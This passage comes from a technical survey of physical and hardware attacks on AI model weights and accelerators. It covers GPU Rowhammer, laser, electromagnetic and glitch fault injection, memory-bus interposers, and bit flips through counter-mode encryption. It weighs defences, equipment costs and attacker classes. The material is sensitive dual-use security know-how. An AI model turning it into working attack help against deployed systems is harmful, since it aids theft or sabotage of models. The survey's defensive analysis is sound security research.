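Finally, the attacker has to know the memory layout. NVIDIA doesn't reveal which addresses are physically adjacent, so Lin and colleagues inferred this from small differences in access time. They then used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory to place the victim's weights where bits were prone to flip. Both steps would be harder if the system placed data unpredictably.

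In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues objected that *GPUHammer* had tested only one GPU and found only eight bit flips. Error-correcting memory, which was turned off in that experiment, also seemed an adequate defense. SecurityWeek reports that NVIDIA confirmed the findings and referred customers to that defense.

That answer became weaker in September 2026. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, spent more of the available time on the rows next to their target and less on decoys. With error correction off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. Error correction on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. They found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. Error correction can miss three flips or make them worse.

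With error correction on, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. They also used such errors to gain administrator rights on the host computer, after about four days of preparation on a GPU they had to themselves.

These exploits didn't involve a neural network. But an attacker with administrator rights could probably copy or replace any unprotected model on that machine, without having to flip a bit in a particular weight. The new attack still produced no flips on the HBM cards or the newer GDDR6 cards that the researchers tested.

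### Which results still need a laser

An attacker who only wants wrong answers can get them without a laser. One electromagnetic pulse ruined a commercial accelerator's accuracy until the next reload, and one bit flip caused by Rowhammer did the same to a floating-point model on a GPU. Electromagnetic pulses can also cause skipped instructions. Hommes and colleagues report that Gaine's team used single pulses to end a convolution loop early, corrupt biases and disturb activation functions, as the team had done with a laser.

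The cheaper methods have done better than lasers at producing a chosen wrong answer on real chips. Hommes and colleagues classify all seven laser experiments in their overview as untargeted. The clock glitch on softmax always produced the first class, and the backdoor produced a label the attacker had picked, but only in a model the attacker had already altered.

An attacker needs single-bit precision when the attack depends on knowing exactly what the fault did. Dumont and colleagues set chosen weight bits, and *FaultyGarble* changed one bit of an instruction. An electromagnetic pulse or a glitch that alters an uncertain number of bits would work poorly for either attack. Rowhammer can flip single bits, but only in memory cells that happen to be weak.

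The same applies to the safe-error attack on weights, because the attacker has to know which bit the fault forced. Other ways of extracting weights may tolerate less precise faults. Hommes and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Mun's team used electromagnetic pulses on an 8-bit microcontroller to recover weights and biases from a network's output layer. Among these fault experiments, only the laser attack on the small digit network also recovered weight bits from the earlier layers.

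## Defences and how they were tested

A defence usually blocks one step of an attack but not the others. Encryption makes recorded data unreadable but doesn't hide memory addresses, and a check on the stored weights doesn't detect a fault inside the processor. Researchers have often measured or calculated the overhead of a defence, but have rarely tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

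### Fresh encryption and replay checks

The passive attacks on server memory relied on deterministic encryption. To prevent them, the memory controller can keep a counter for each piece of memory, increase it with every write and include it in the encryption:

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, counter, value).

An attacker who records the bus can no longer build a dictionary, but an attacker with an active interposer can still replace the ciphertext. The controller can detect the replacement by checking an authentication tag at every read. The tag is a short code that the controller calculates from the key, address, counter and data.

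The tag alone doesn't stop a replay. If the counters are also in external memory, the attacker can put back an old value with its old counter and tag, and all three will match. The chip therefore has to keep something that the attacker can't reset to an old value. In an integrity tree, each counter protects a group of counters in the level below, up to a root that never leaves the chip.

If each 64-byte line of memory needs an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag, these take up a quarter as much space as the data, and the upper levels of the tree add a little more. In a tree where each node covers eight nodes below it, 512 MB of memory needs eight levels and 1 TB needs twelve, and a read may require a check at each level. This helps explain why Intel dropped the tree when it extended SGX to 1 TB.

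Weights are easier to protect than most data because inference never changes them. With a new key for each model and a tag that depends on the address, the chip could detect any altered or moved weight without version counters or an integrity tree. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes would add 12.5% to memory use and traffic.

Encrypting the PCIe link blocks the recording step of the Hermes attack. According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's confidential mode also encrypts NVLink connections between protected GPUs, but not the InfiniBand or Ethernet connections between racks. A model that runs on several racks needs separate encryption for those connections.

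### Tessera: decryption on the way into the accelerator

In many edge devices, the main processor and the AI accelerator share one memory. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) showed that anyone with administrator rights on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier board could copy every weight of three small models from this memory without exploiting a bug.

Tessera, the proposed defence, keeps the weights encrypted in the shared memory. A circuit between the memory and the accelerator decrypts each 64-byte line on its way into the accelerator's own SRAM, so someone who taps the memory bus records only ciphertext.

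Decryption normally has to wait for the data to arrive. Tessera avoids most of this delay with counter mode, in which the circuit encrypts a number based on the address to produce a string of bits called the keystream. It then calculates

weight = ciphertext XOR keystream.

The address is available as soon as the accelerator requests the data, so the circuit can generate the keystream during the memory access. On the Jetson board, a memory access took 43.2 nanoseconds and generating the keystream took 16.8 nanoseconds. Doing one after the other would take 60 nanoseconds and cut throughput to 72% of the maximum. If they overlap, only the XOR adds a delay, and the calculated throughput is 98.5%.

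Nobody has built the circuit. Naskar measured the two times on existing computers, using encryption software in place of the circuit, and calculated that the circuit would take up 0.04 mm² of chip area, less than 0.02% of a Jetson AGX Orin chip, and use 90 milliwatts of power. Two details of the design also need work. Its formula gives one counter value per 64-byte line, but AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so each line would need four. The counter also depends on the physical address, so a developer who encrypts the weights in advance would have to know where in memory each device will load them.

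Naskar also claims that page-level encryption can increase memory traffic to up to 32 times its original level, and names Intel's and AMD's memory encryption as examples. These examples are doubtful because those products encrypt 16-byte blocks and shouldn't need to fetch a whole 4 KB page to decrypt a few bytes.

Naskar assumes an attacker who controls the operating system, can probe the memory bus and can replace or replay ciphertext, but excludes attackers who open the chip, measure its power draw or inject faults. The addresses remain visible, so an attacker might still infer the architecture from a memory trace. Naskar suggests reshaping the traffic to prevent this but leaves the design for later.

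### Hiding the access pattern

Oblivious RAM hides which data a program reads by moving the data after every access. In Path ORAM, a well-known version, the chip arranges blocks of data in a binary tree and keeps a private record of their positions. To read a block, it reads every node on the block's path from the root to a leaf. It then assigns the block to a new random path and writes the nodes back, so an observer sees a series of random paths.

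For 1 GB of weights in 64-byte blocks, Path ORAM would need a tree with about 25 levels. With four blocks per node, a single read becomes 100 reads and 100 writes. Larger blocks and a cache for the top of the tree would reduce this extra traffic, but even a small fraction of it would slow inference considerably. Path ORAM also doesn't hide the number of accesses, which could reveal something about the size of a layer.

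Dummy traffic is an option with lower overhead. In the earlier example, an attacker divided 73,728 weight bytes by 64 × 128 and got *K*² = 9, a 3×3 kernel. If the chip always read 131,072 bytes for this layer, the same division would give 16, or a 4×4 kernel. The chip would read 78% more data for the weights, and an attacker who suspected padding would have to consider several kernel sizes. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues for traffic with a constant shape in language-model accelerators but gives no measurements.

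### CloakLM: a shuffled layout in GPU memory

CloakLM is software that leaves the weights unencrypted but makes them harder to reassemble. It loads the layers in random order, scatters their 2 MB pages across GPU memory and sends dummy traffic over PCIe. The GPU still finds each weight through its normal address translation.

The researchers tested the defence on NVIDIA L40S cards. They ran an attack that copies GPU memory, but emulated the PCIe probe by recording transfers in software.

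| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | Not even 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a two-class image model rebuilt from emulated PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

The dummy traffic added 9.1 seconds to the loading time for a model with 8 billion weights and 35.5 seconds for one with 30 billion. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Once the model was running, CloakLM caused no measurable delay unless it reshuffled the pages often.

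*CloakLM* assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and one correct input-output pair, but can't control the host computer or see its record of where the pages are. The defence therefore wouldn't stop a dishonest operator who controls the operating system, an attacker that Tessera is meant to resist.

The attacker in these tests knew the architecture but used reconstruction methods from earlier attacks that rely on an orderly layout. The paper aims to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model, and eight hours without success is far from enough to show that. The paper also calls the cards' memory HBM, although the L40S uses GDDR6, so the results don't show whether anyone could probe HBM.

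### Why encryption alone doesn't keep a model correct

An attacker who can't read an encrypted weight may still be able to damage it. In counter mode, changing one bit of the ciphertext changes the same bit of the weight. Suppose the weight is 3 and the keystream is 10110101:

| | Ciphertext | After decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10110110 | 00000011 = 3 |
| Top bit changed | 00110110 | 10000011 = −125 |

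The attacker doesn't need the key to cause this change, so Tessera in its current form would let someone with an active interposer carry out a bit-flip attack on a model whose weights they already know. Naskar calls the missing integrity check "a security-critical gap" and sketches a solution with authentication tags and an integrity tree, but hasn't worked out its overhead.

AES-XTS, the encryption method used in server processors, prevents an attacker from controlling how the decrypted data changes. Changing one ciphertext bit makes the whole 16-byte block decrypt to what looks like random data. If the block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, the attacker has only a 1 in 256 chance of giving a particular weight a chosen value.

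The random values can still ruin the model, especially if it uses floating-point numbers. A block holds eight BF16 weights, and each random weight has a one in four chance of being at least 2⁶⁵ in size or not a valid number. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight is

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 90%.

A garbled block would probably do less damage to an 8-bit model, because none of its integer weights can leave the normal range. ResNet-18 tolerated 100 random bit flips well in a simulation by Rakin and colleagues. A garbled block contains only about 64 flips, although they are all in 16 neighbouring weights.

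Memory encryption also does nothing about faults that occur after decryption, such as a skipped instruction or a changed value in a register.

### Checks at load time and during inference

When a device starts, it can calculate a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights and compare it with the correct one. This catches someone who has altered the stored model, but it misses a laser fault that occurs only during a read:

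1. At start-up, the program reads the weight 3 from flash and the hash is correct.
2. During inference, the laser fires while the processor reads the same weight, so the processor calculates with −125.
3. If the program checks the hash again afterwards, it reads 3 from flash and finds nothing wrong.

To catch the fault, a check has to cover the copy that the processor uses. One method from fault-tolerant computing adds up the weights in advance. In the cat-and-dog example, the cat's weights are 3 and 10 and the dog's are 10 and 4, which gives sums of 13 and 14. For activations of 2 and 5, the two scores must add up to

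13×2 + 14×5 = 96.

The correct scores, 56 and 40, pass this test. If the laser turns the 3 into −125, the scores become −200 and 40, which add up to −160 instead of 96. In a layer with 1,000 outputs, the check needs only about 0.1% more multiplications. It would miss a fault in a later step, such as ReLU or the choice of the highest score. None of the laser experiments described earlier tested the check.

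Most defences designed for neural networks deal with flips that stay in memory, as in a Rowhammer attack. Velčický and colleagues give these figures for some of them:

| Defence | Method | Claimed protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Checks a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights | Detects 96.1% of attacks on ResNet-18 | Under 1% more computation, 5.6 KB |
| HASHTAG | Compares hashes of the model while it runs | Detects 100% of attacks on ResNet-18 | 0.01% more computation, 1.8 KB |
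| Aegis | Ends the calculation after a randomly chosen layer | Attacks succeed 5–10 times less often | Over three times the space for small networks |
| RA-BNN | Uses weights of only one bit | Over 125 times more resistant to the bit-flip attack | Four times the model size, and retraining |

The checksums seem to add very little overhead, but they must be stored in memory the attacker can't change. Velčický and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about RADAR could defeat it with one more fault.

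### Codes that make each change harder

Velčický and colleagues designed their own defence, DeepNcode, to increase the number of bit flips an attacker needs. In ordinary 4-bit storage, −1 is 1111 and 7 is 0111, so a single flip changes either value into the other. DeepNcode stores each 4-bit weight as a longer codeword. In the 7-bit version, the codewords for −1 and 7 differ in all seven bits.

The researchers gave the most distant codewords to pairs of weights that differ only in the top bit, because simulated attacks changed that bit most often. With 12-bit codewords for 8-bit weights, the average number of bit flips needed to ruin ResNet-20 rose from 19 to about 223. The encoded weights take up 50% more memory.

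Velčický and colleagues calculated the figure of 223 flips from attacks on unprotected networks. They listed the weights that changed and counted how many flips the same changes would need with the code. An attacker who took the code into account might choose other changes and need far fewer flips, because the code guarantees only that any two codewords differ in at least three bits.

Decoding the weights before every inference would add about 37% to the running time of a 4-bit ResNet-20. The researchers suggest decoding only once every 1,000 inferences, since a Rowhammer attack on the protected model would take over 11 seconds. They seem to have multiplied by the flipping rate instead of dividing by it. At the 0.31 flips per second they cite, the attack's 36 flips would take almost two minutes, which leaves more time for checks than they claim.

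That schedule doesn't work well against laser attacks, because a fault that lasts for only one read could occur between two checks. Velčický and colleagues also assume that the decoding program is safe because it is usually stored in flash memory. That assumption is reasonable for Rowhammer, but lasers have changed instructions on their way from flash to the processor.

Error-correcting memory applies a similar idea to all kinds of data. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data (12.5% extra), so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues tested this defence on real hardware and defeated it with *GPUThor*, an attack designed for that purpose.

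Das and colleagues propose error correction for the scales of quantized models, but they haven't tested this either. A whole layer may share one scale, so a single flip there can do a lot of damage. Because there are few scales, protecting them should take little memory.

### Running the calculation twice

A device can also repeat the calculation and compare the answers. This takes twice the time, or twice the chip area if two circuits work in parallel. It catches a laser fault that affects only one run, but if Rowhammer has changed a weight in memory, both runs use the wrong weight and give the same wrong answer.

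An attacker who knows about the repetition can also try to cause the same fault twice. Velčický and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment on an encryption chip in which two simultaneous laser faults defeated this kind of protection.

### Sensors and shields

A light sensor is a small circuit on the chip that reacts when a laser hits it. The chip can then reset itself or erase its keys. A laser spot may be only a few micrometres wide, so the designer needs many sensors. Placing one every 100 µm on a 5 by 5 mm chip would take 2,500 sensors, and a 15 µm spot could still fall between them. Sensors that need power would also miss the laser attack on unpowered flash.

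A metal shield over the front of the chip makes it harder to place a probe or aim a laser there. It doesn't block laser light entering through the back, which is the route attackers usually take.

Voltage sensors may help against glitches. One type sends a signal through a chain of logic gates and measures how far it gets in a fixed time. When the voltage drops, the gates slow down and the signal doesn't get as far.

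In *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2023) put such a sensor on an FPGA running NVIDIA's open accelerator design. A small neural network analysed the readings and detected attacks with 94.0% accuracy. Yan and colleagues report that it also recognised attacks designed to evade it. All the attacks tested were altered inputs, hidden triggers or attempts to copy the model through queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sensor would detect a voltage glitch, let alone a laser pulse that changes one bit.

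Das and colleagues suggest building monitors for voltage, timing and program flow into a small reconfigurable area of the accelerator, so that the manufacturer could update them after a new attack appears. They rate the hardware and performance overhead as "medium" without measuring it, and note that badly chosen thresholds would cause false alarms.

### Enclosures and the SL5 draft

A tamper-responding enclosure is designed to stop an attacker from reaching the wires or the silicon. It surrounds the electronics with a mesh of fine conducting tracks, and a battery-powered circuit monitors the mesh. If someone drills through the mesh, a track breaks or touches another, and the circuit erases the secret keys. Banks use devices with such enclosures to protect their encryption keys.

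The method is harder to apply to a GPU, which produces far more heat and needs openings for cooling and fast cables. The GPU may also have to erase the plaintext weights as well as the keys. An H100 with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second would need at least 24 milliseconds to overwrite all its memory, and it would need power throughout.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose requirements for protecting AI models against the most capable states. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. For accelerators that handle the most sensitive models, the draft requires:

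- identity and encryption keys in hardware that the host computer can't read
- memory isolation that the accelerator controls, so that a compromised host can't switch it off
- encryption on all links between accelerators
- a signature check on all code before it runs
- tamper protection wherever confidential data exists in plaintext, including the compute cores and memory

The last requirement is the most relevant to probes and lasers, but also the least specific. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment and says the response to tampering may include erasing sensitive data. It calls for buyers to test a sample of accelerators for memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware, but the listed tests don't include trying to get past the tamper protection.

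Current products don't meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the processor's trusted execution environment. That dependence matters because TEE.fail let an attacker forge a processor's attestation.

The draft also calls for keeping the accelerators in shielded racks, inside rooms with controlled entrances where nobody may work alone. An organization can arrange this without the chip manufacturer, but the accelerator features take years to develop, so the draft advises organizations to approach manufacturers while engineers are still designing the chips.

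## Equipment, access and cost: why physical attacks are rarer

A physical attacker needs equipment and also has to learn how the target works, get to it, prepare it and accept that some attempts will fail. The money and effort required differ greatly between a bus tap and a laser, and there are cheaper and easier ways to get the same result as either.

### What the equipment costs

Equipment for attacking server memory has become cheap. SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM used $10 of equipment and that Battering RAM's interposer cost $50, consistent with KU Leuven's figure of under 50 euros. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) prices the interposers in Battering RAM and WireTap at $50 to $1,000.

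The DDR5 set-up for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at around $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call a vast overestimate. They bought their parts second-hand, including an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals) not designed for this job.

Prices for fault injection vary more. *A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates $50 to $600 for voltage or clock glitching, $4,000 to over $10,000 for electromagnetic pulses, and $500 to over $50,000 for lasers. In their 2024 conference talk *Laser Beams & Light Streams*, Beaumont and Trowell put a new laser bench at $150,000 or more and a used one at $5,000 to $20,000. They had a reason to stress the high price because they were presenting a cheap alternative, but they note that the laser alone can cost over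 $30,000.

In the table below, the prices come from these sources. The other columns are rough judgements based on the experiments in earlier sections.

| Equipment | Price | Skill | Preparation | Time at the victim device | Risk of destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe analyser | No reliable figure | Expert reverse engineering | A database of commands and routines for each type of GPU | Fitting the analyser, then one start-up and one inference | Low |
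| DDR4 interposer | $50–1,000 | Electronics, and expert knowledge of the processor | Building the board, studying the protected program | Fitting the board, then as long as the attack runs | Low |
| DDR5 interposer | Under $1,000 | The same, plus control of the operating system | Working out which addresses use the tapped module | Reportedly three minutes | Low |
| Voltage or clock glitcher | $50–600 | Moderate | Finding the right moment on an identical device | Seconds to hours | Low to moderate |
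| Electromagnetic pulser | $4,000–10,000+ | Moderate to high | Thousands of trials or more to find a sensitive spot | Minutes, if the settings work on the victim's device | Moderate, with frequent crashes |
| Laser bench | $5,000–20,000 used, $150,000+ new | High | Opening the package, often thinning the silicon, mapping the chip | Hours | High |

The three-minute figure for TEE.fail comes from a news report quoted by Schneier. It probably covers only the final step, because the attacker first has to take over the operating system and find out where the processor puts its data.

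More expensive equipment isn't always more reliable. Liu, Wang and colleagues list success rates of 1.4% for glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers, but each figure comes from a different experiment. The voltage glitches of Hommes and colleagues almost never failed in the convolutional layers. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average, which is only practical with plenty of time beside the device.

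### The $30 flashgun

The best-known argument that laser attacks are cheap comes from *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002), in which Skorobogatov and Anderson changed bits in a microcontroller with a camera flashgun bought second-hand for $30. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the first optical attacks also used an $8 laser pointer.

Skorobogatov and Anderson's $30 covered only the flashgun. They attached it to a probing station, a laboratory instrument for examining bare chips, and used the station's microscope at 1,500 times magnification. They also had to remove the chip's packaging. Someone without access to a laboratory would have had to buy or borrow the other equipment.

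With this equipment, Skorobogatov and Anderson could set or reset any single bit in the chip's 68 bytes of SRAM. But they found it very difficult to control where the light fell, because a flashgun's light is uneven and contains many wavelengths, and they suggested using a laser instead. They filled the memory, fired the flash and read the memory out again, so the experiment didn't test whether they could change a bit at a chosen moment. An attacker would also need to control the timing to hit one weight or instruction during inference. Skorobogatov and Anderson expected moderately expensive equipment to make such timing possible.

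Newer chips are harder to attack with cheap light sources. *Optical Fault Masking Attacks* (2010) explains that a chip with three or more metal layers can be attacked with light only through its back, which requires a more powerful laser and better optics, the expensive parts of the setup.

Beaumont and Trowell tried to bring the price down again by using a weak laser that shines for longer. Their tool slows the target's clock to give the light time to take effect. This is easy on a hobby board whose clock comes from a separate part, but harder on a chip that generates its own. The chip also has to be open, as in 2002. NetSPI's *Pew Pew, Precisely* says that the approach "isn't universal" and that the results depend on the chip's memory timing and logic.

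A professional bench gives the attacker better control over where and when a fault occurs, which can be enough to attack a finished security product. *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, by Hériveaux, describes a laser attack on the ATECC508A, a commercial chip that many connected devices use for authentication. Hériveaux also notes that basic microcontrollers are vulnerable to low-budget attacks. An attacker who wants the contents of one may have no reason to buy a laser.

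### Fixed costs and costs per device

Skorobogatov and Anderson distinguished the cost of equipping a laboratory from the effort spent on each chip. Invasive attacks, which make contact with the circuits inside a chip, needed expensive equipment and moderate effort per chip. Power analysis, a non-invasive attack, needed moderately expensive equipment and some work on each type of device, but could then be repeated with little effort. They considered non-invasive attacks particularly attractive for that reason.

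The same division works for attacks on models. If *F* is the fixed cost of equipment and reverse engineering, *c* is the cost of one attempt and *p* is the chance that it succeeds, then attacking *N* devices costs on average

total = *F* + *N* × *c*/*p*.

The cost of an attempt includes getting access, preparing the device and replacing any device that breaks.

This example uses the equipment prices given above, but all its other numbers are invented. Reverse engineering costs $100,000 for either attack. An attempt to tap an unencrypted memory bus costs $10,000 and works half the time, so each success costs $20,000 on average. An attempt with a laser costs $5,000 and works a quarter of the time, so the average cost per success is also $20,000.

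| | Bus tap, one model copied | Laser, 1 device | Laser, 10 devices | Laser, 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $1,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Reverse engineering | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Access, preparation, failures | $20,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $121,000 | $270,000 | $450,000 | $2,250,000 |

If a memory tap still cost $170,000, the first column would total $290,000. The tap is now 170 times cheaper, but the whole attack costs only 58% less. A used laser bench for $10,000 would cut the cost of attacking one device by about half, from $270,000 to $130,000, but would cut the cost of attacking 100 devices by only 6%.

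The bus tap has just one column because an attacker who copies the weights once has them for every device with the same model, whereas a laser attacker has to start again at each device. Even for lasting faults, such as those Grandamme and colleagues caused in unpowered flash, the attacker has to prepare every chip separately.

Someone who wants many devices to give wrong answers may therefore do better by copying the model and using the copy to make adversarial examples, as Hu and colleagues did with an extracted architecture. The attacker still has to present the altered input to each device, but that may only require a sticker or an image file.

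### Cheaper routes to the same result

Attackers can often skip the hardware entirely.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Cost of the next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus tap | Physical access to one machine | The weights, if the traffic is unencrypted | Nothing for devices with the same model |
| Laser fault | An opened chip, and time beside it | Usually wrong answers from one device | Access and preparation again |
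| Query-based extraction | An account and many queries | An imitation of the model | A new set of queries for each model |
| Stolen credentials | The account of someone who can read the weights | An exact copy | Possibly nothing, if the account opens several models |
| Rowhammer | A program on the victim's machine, and vulnerable memory | Wrong answers, or in one attack control of the machine | Sharing a machine with the next victim |

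Stealing credentials is the closest alternative to tapping a bus, because both can give an exact copy of the model. But a thief with credentials doesn't need to know which GPU the victim uses or what its commands look like. The weights also arrive as a complete, labelled file, whereas data recorded from a bus has to be sorted. An online thief can try many companies from one place, and a failed attempt doesn't destroy anything or risk the thief being caught on site.

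Query-based extraction is often good enough for an attacker who only wants a model that does the same job, but it is less useful to one who needs the original weights, for example to search for which bits to flip. Rowhammer needs no equipment, but it works only on some memory chips and can take days to prepare.

Physical attacks remain useful where these routes are closed. A device without a network connection has no online accounts to steal, and a customer who has licensed a sealed machine can't get the weights by logging in. That was the situation in the Hermes attack, where Zhu and colleagues give an example licence fee of a million dollars a year. At that price, avoiding the fee would recover the imagined $121,000 in less than two months.

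### Testing the claim that physical attacks are rare

Official guides to AI attacks list few physical ones. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) sorts attacks into 12 types. One type, side-channel attacks, includes physical surveillance and interference. The guide cites ten works for this type, and only one, the BarraCUDA attack on a small GPU board, requires physical access to the device.

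The guide's entries reflect published research more than actual crime. For the second edition, the institute reviewed papers from four academic security conferences and added 64 of them. Conferences select for novelty, so they may accept a paper on a new way of reading a GPU but not one on a routine password theft. The guide also leaves out the theft of models through ordinary network break-ins, because it covers only attacks specific to AI. Counting its entries would make everyday theft look rarer than physical attacks, which is almost certainly wrong.

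MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is closer to practice because it links techniques to documented cases. In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) compared ATLAS with their own list of eleven attack types and found no ATLAS entry that matched Rowhammer. But their list had no separate type for bus probing or lasers, so the comparison can't show whether ATLAS covers them. A technique with no heading in ATLAS could also still appear in one of its case studies.

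A proper count would have to go through those case studies and the public AI incident databases one by one. Even a count of zero would mean only that nobody had reported an attack. Suppose that 20 physical attacks had taken place and that each had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance of seeing no reports at all would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of seeing no public reports would be about one in a million. A lack of reports is therefore good evidence that attacks are rare only where victims notice attacks and talk about them.

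Victims of these attacks might well not notice them. A passive tap leaves no sign in the data, and a transient laser fault may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Someone who opens their own edge device at home also has no reason to tell the manufacturer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues list real-life targets of physical attacks, including a smart meter, a SpaceX Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch, car control units and cryptocurrency hardware wallets. None of the targets was a machine learning model, but the list shows that people can attack finished products as well as the laboratory boards used in most of the neural network experiments. Researchers carried out some of these attacks to test the products, so the list doesn't show how often criminals do the same.

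### Why attackers might hold back

Equipment cost is the easiest explanation to test, because memory taps have become much cheaper. If cost was the main obstacle, attacks on servers should now become noticeably more common. It's too early to tell, since researchers published the cheap designs only in 2025 and victims often report attacks late or never. But the parts for TEE.fail were already available second-hand, so for some time the main obstacle had been not knowing that they would work, and publishing the method has reduced that obstacle too.

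Defenders have reacted as though physical access matters more than the price of equipment. Chuang and colleagues report that several services built on trusted execution environments are starting to check whether a processor is in a secure cloud facility. Some are also working on lists of individual processors whose locations they trust. These measures exclude machines that a stranger keeps at home, but they don't make an interposer more expensive.

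Lack of access explains much of why physical attacks are rare in data centres, but not why none have been reported on edge devices, since anyone can buy a camera or a smart speaker and open it. The low value of the models on these devices seems to be a more important reason. The networks in the laser experiments classify digits, flowers or pictures of clothes, and a competent student could train a replacement in an afternoon. A manufacturer's own model might be worth more, but a competitor could often use a free model instead.

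Attackers also usually have trouble getting physical access to valuable models. Companies keep their most expensive models in guarded buildings, while the models that attackers can easily get hold of are small and cheap to replace. A private model on a customer's own premises, as in the Hermes scenario, is one of the few exceptions. Zhu and colleagues mention self-driving cars and surveillance devices as further examples. If manufacturers put more valuable models into such products, physical attacks should become more attractive even if the equipment doesn't get cheaper.

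Easier software routes help explain the rarity of physical attacks in both places, but only while they stay easier. If a company protects its accounts well and limits queries, a bus tap becomes more attractive by comparison. Physical attacks may also only seem rare because they are under-reported. This explanation is least convincing for attacks that hobbyists could carry out, since many hobbyists publish their results, and much more plausible for attacks by a spy or an employee.

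### Game consoles and pay-television cards

Physical attacks became common where people had both access to a device and something to gain by attacking it. In the 1990s, pirates extracted secrets from pay-television smartcards and sold copied or altered cards to viewers. When broadcasters disabled pirate cards over the air, some pirates used glitches to revive them. Console owners have long bought modchips, small boards that change how a console starts so that it runs copied or unofficial software. The Nintendo Switch modification listed by Liu, Wang and colleagues is an attack of this kind and uses glitching.

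These attackers owned the device and could take as long as they liked. Many devices also shared the same secret, so one skilled person could do the difficult part and thousands of others could use the result. The tap on the original Xbox, for example, exposed a decryption key that every console of that version contained. The pirates spread the fixed cost over many customers, which brought the cost per device down to the price of a card or a small board.

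Consoles also show that a fault attack can spread widely even though every device needs its own hardware. Customers buy modchips and willingly install them in their own consoles, where they stay. Laser attacks can't spread this way, because no customer would keep a laser bench attached to a camera, but attacks using a cheap glitching board could if people had a reason to want one.

Machine learning devices share some of these conditions, since the owner has the device and every copy may contain the same weights. But the weights of a doorbell camera have no obvious mass market, whereas millions of people wanted free films and games. That could change if a popular device blocked things its owners wanted to do and a small board could remove the restriction.

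If criminals take up memory interposers, blockchain services that rely on trusted execution environments are a more likely first target than a language model, because the operator of a machine can make money directly from the data inside it. Chuang and colleagues attacked software from one such service, BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could see other people's transactions in advance and profit from them without detection. In another service, Secret, one machine's private key gave access to the master key for the whole network, which had a market value of $57 million.

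### Insiders and states

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* treats physical attacks as a serious possibility. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Seven of these methods involve unauthorized physical access, from placing a small device to penetrating hardware security or taking over a site by force. Side-channel attacks and wiretaps are in another category. RAND says attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 methods in the real world, although not necessarily against AI companies.

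The report sorts attackers into five classes by capability and recommends a security level for each. This table's physical measures for the top level come from the later SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Class | Attackers | Physical measures added at the matching level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data centre |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry only with permission, a record of visitors |
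| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Frequent searches for intruders, routine searches for unauthorized devices |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar groups | More guards, a log of all access, no portable devices near the weights |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Shielded racks, and no one alone in the most sensitive areas |

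The searches for unauthorized devices at the third level target the kind of hardware that a bus tap needs. A careful insider may have an advantage here, since a technician may have a good reason to open a server and replace a memory module. RAND's experts largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An insider whose account can already read the weights doesn't need a probe, so it is more useful to a technician who has access to the machines but not to the data.

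States have often paid the fixed cost already. RAND points out that an agency with its own tools and experts spends much less on one more attack than the full development cost. In the illustrative example, an agency that already had the equipment and had done the reverse engineering would pay $20,000 for the bus tap instead of $121,000. It could also accept a much higher price. Thiergart and colleagues argue that the most advanced models will be increasingly valuable for automating AI research inside the companies that own them, which gives states a strong incentive to steal them.

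Some evidence suggests that states work on this scale. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. It also reports that many national security experts said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Public records are therefore a particularly poor guide to these attackers.

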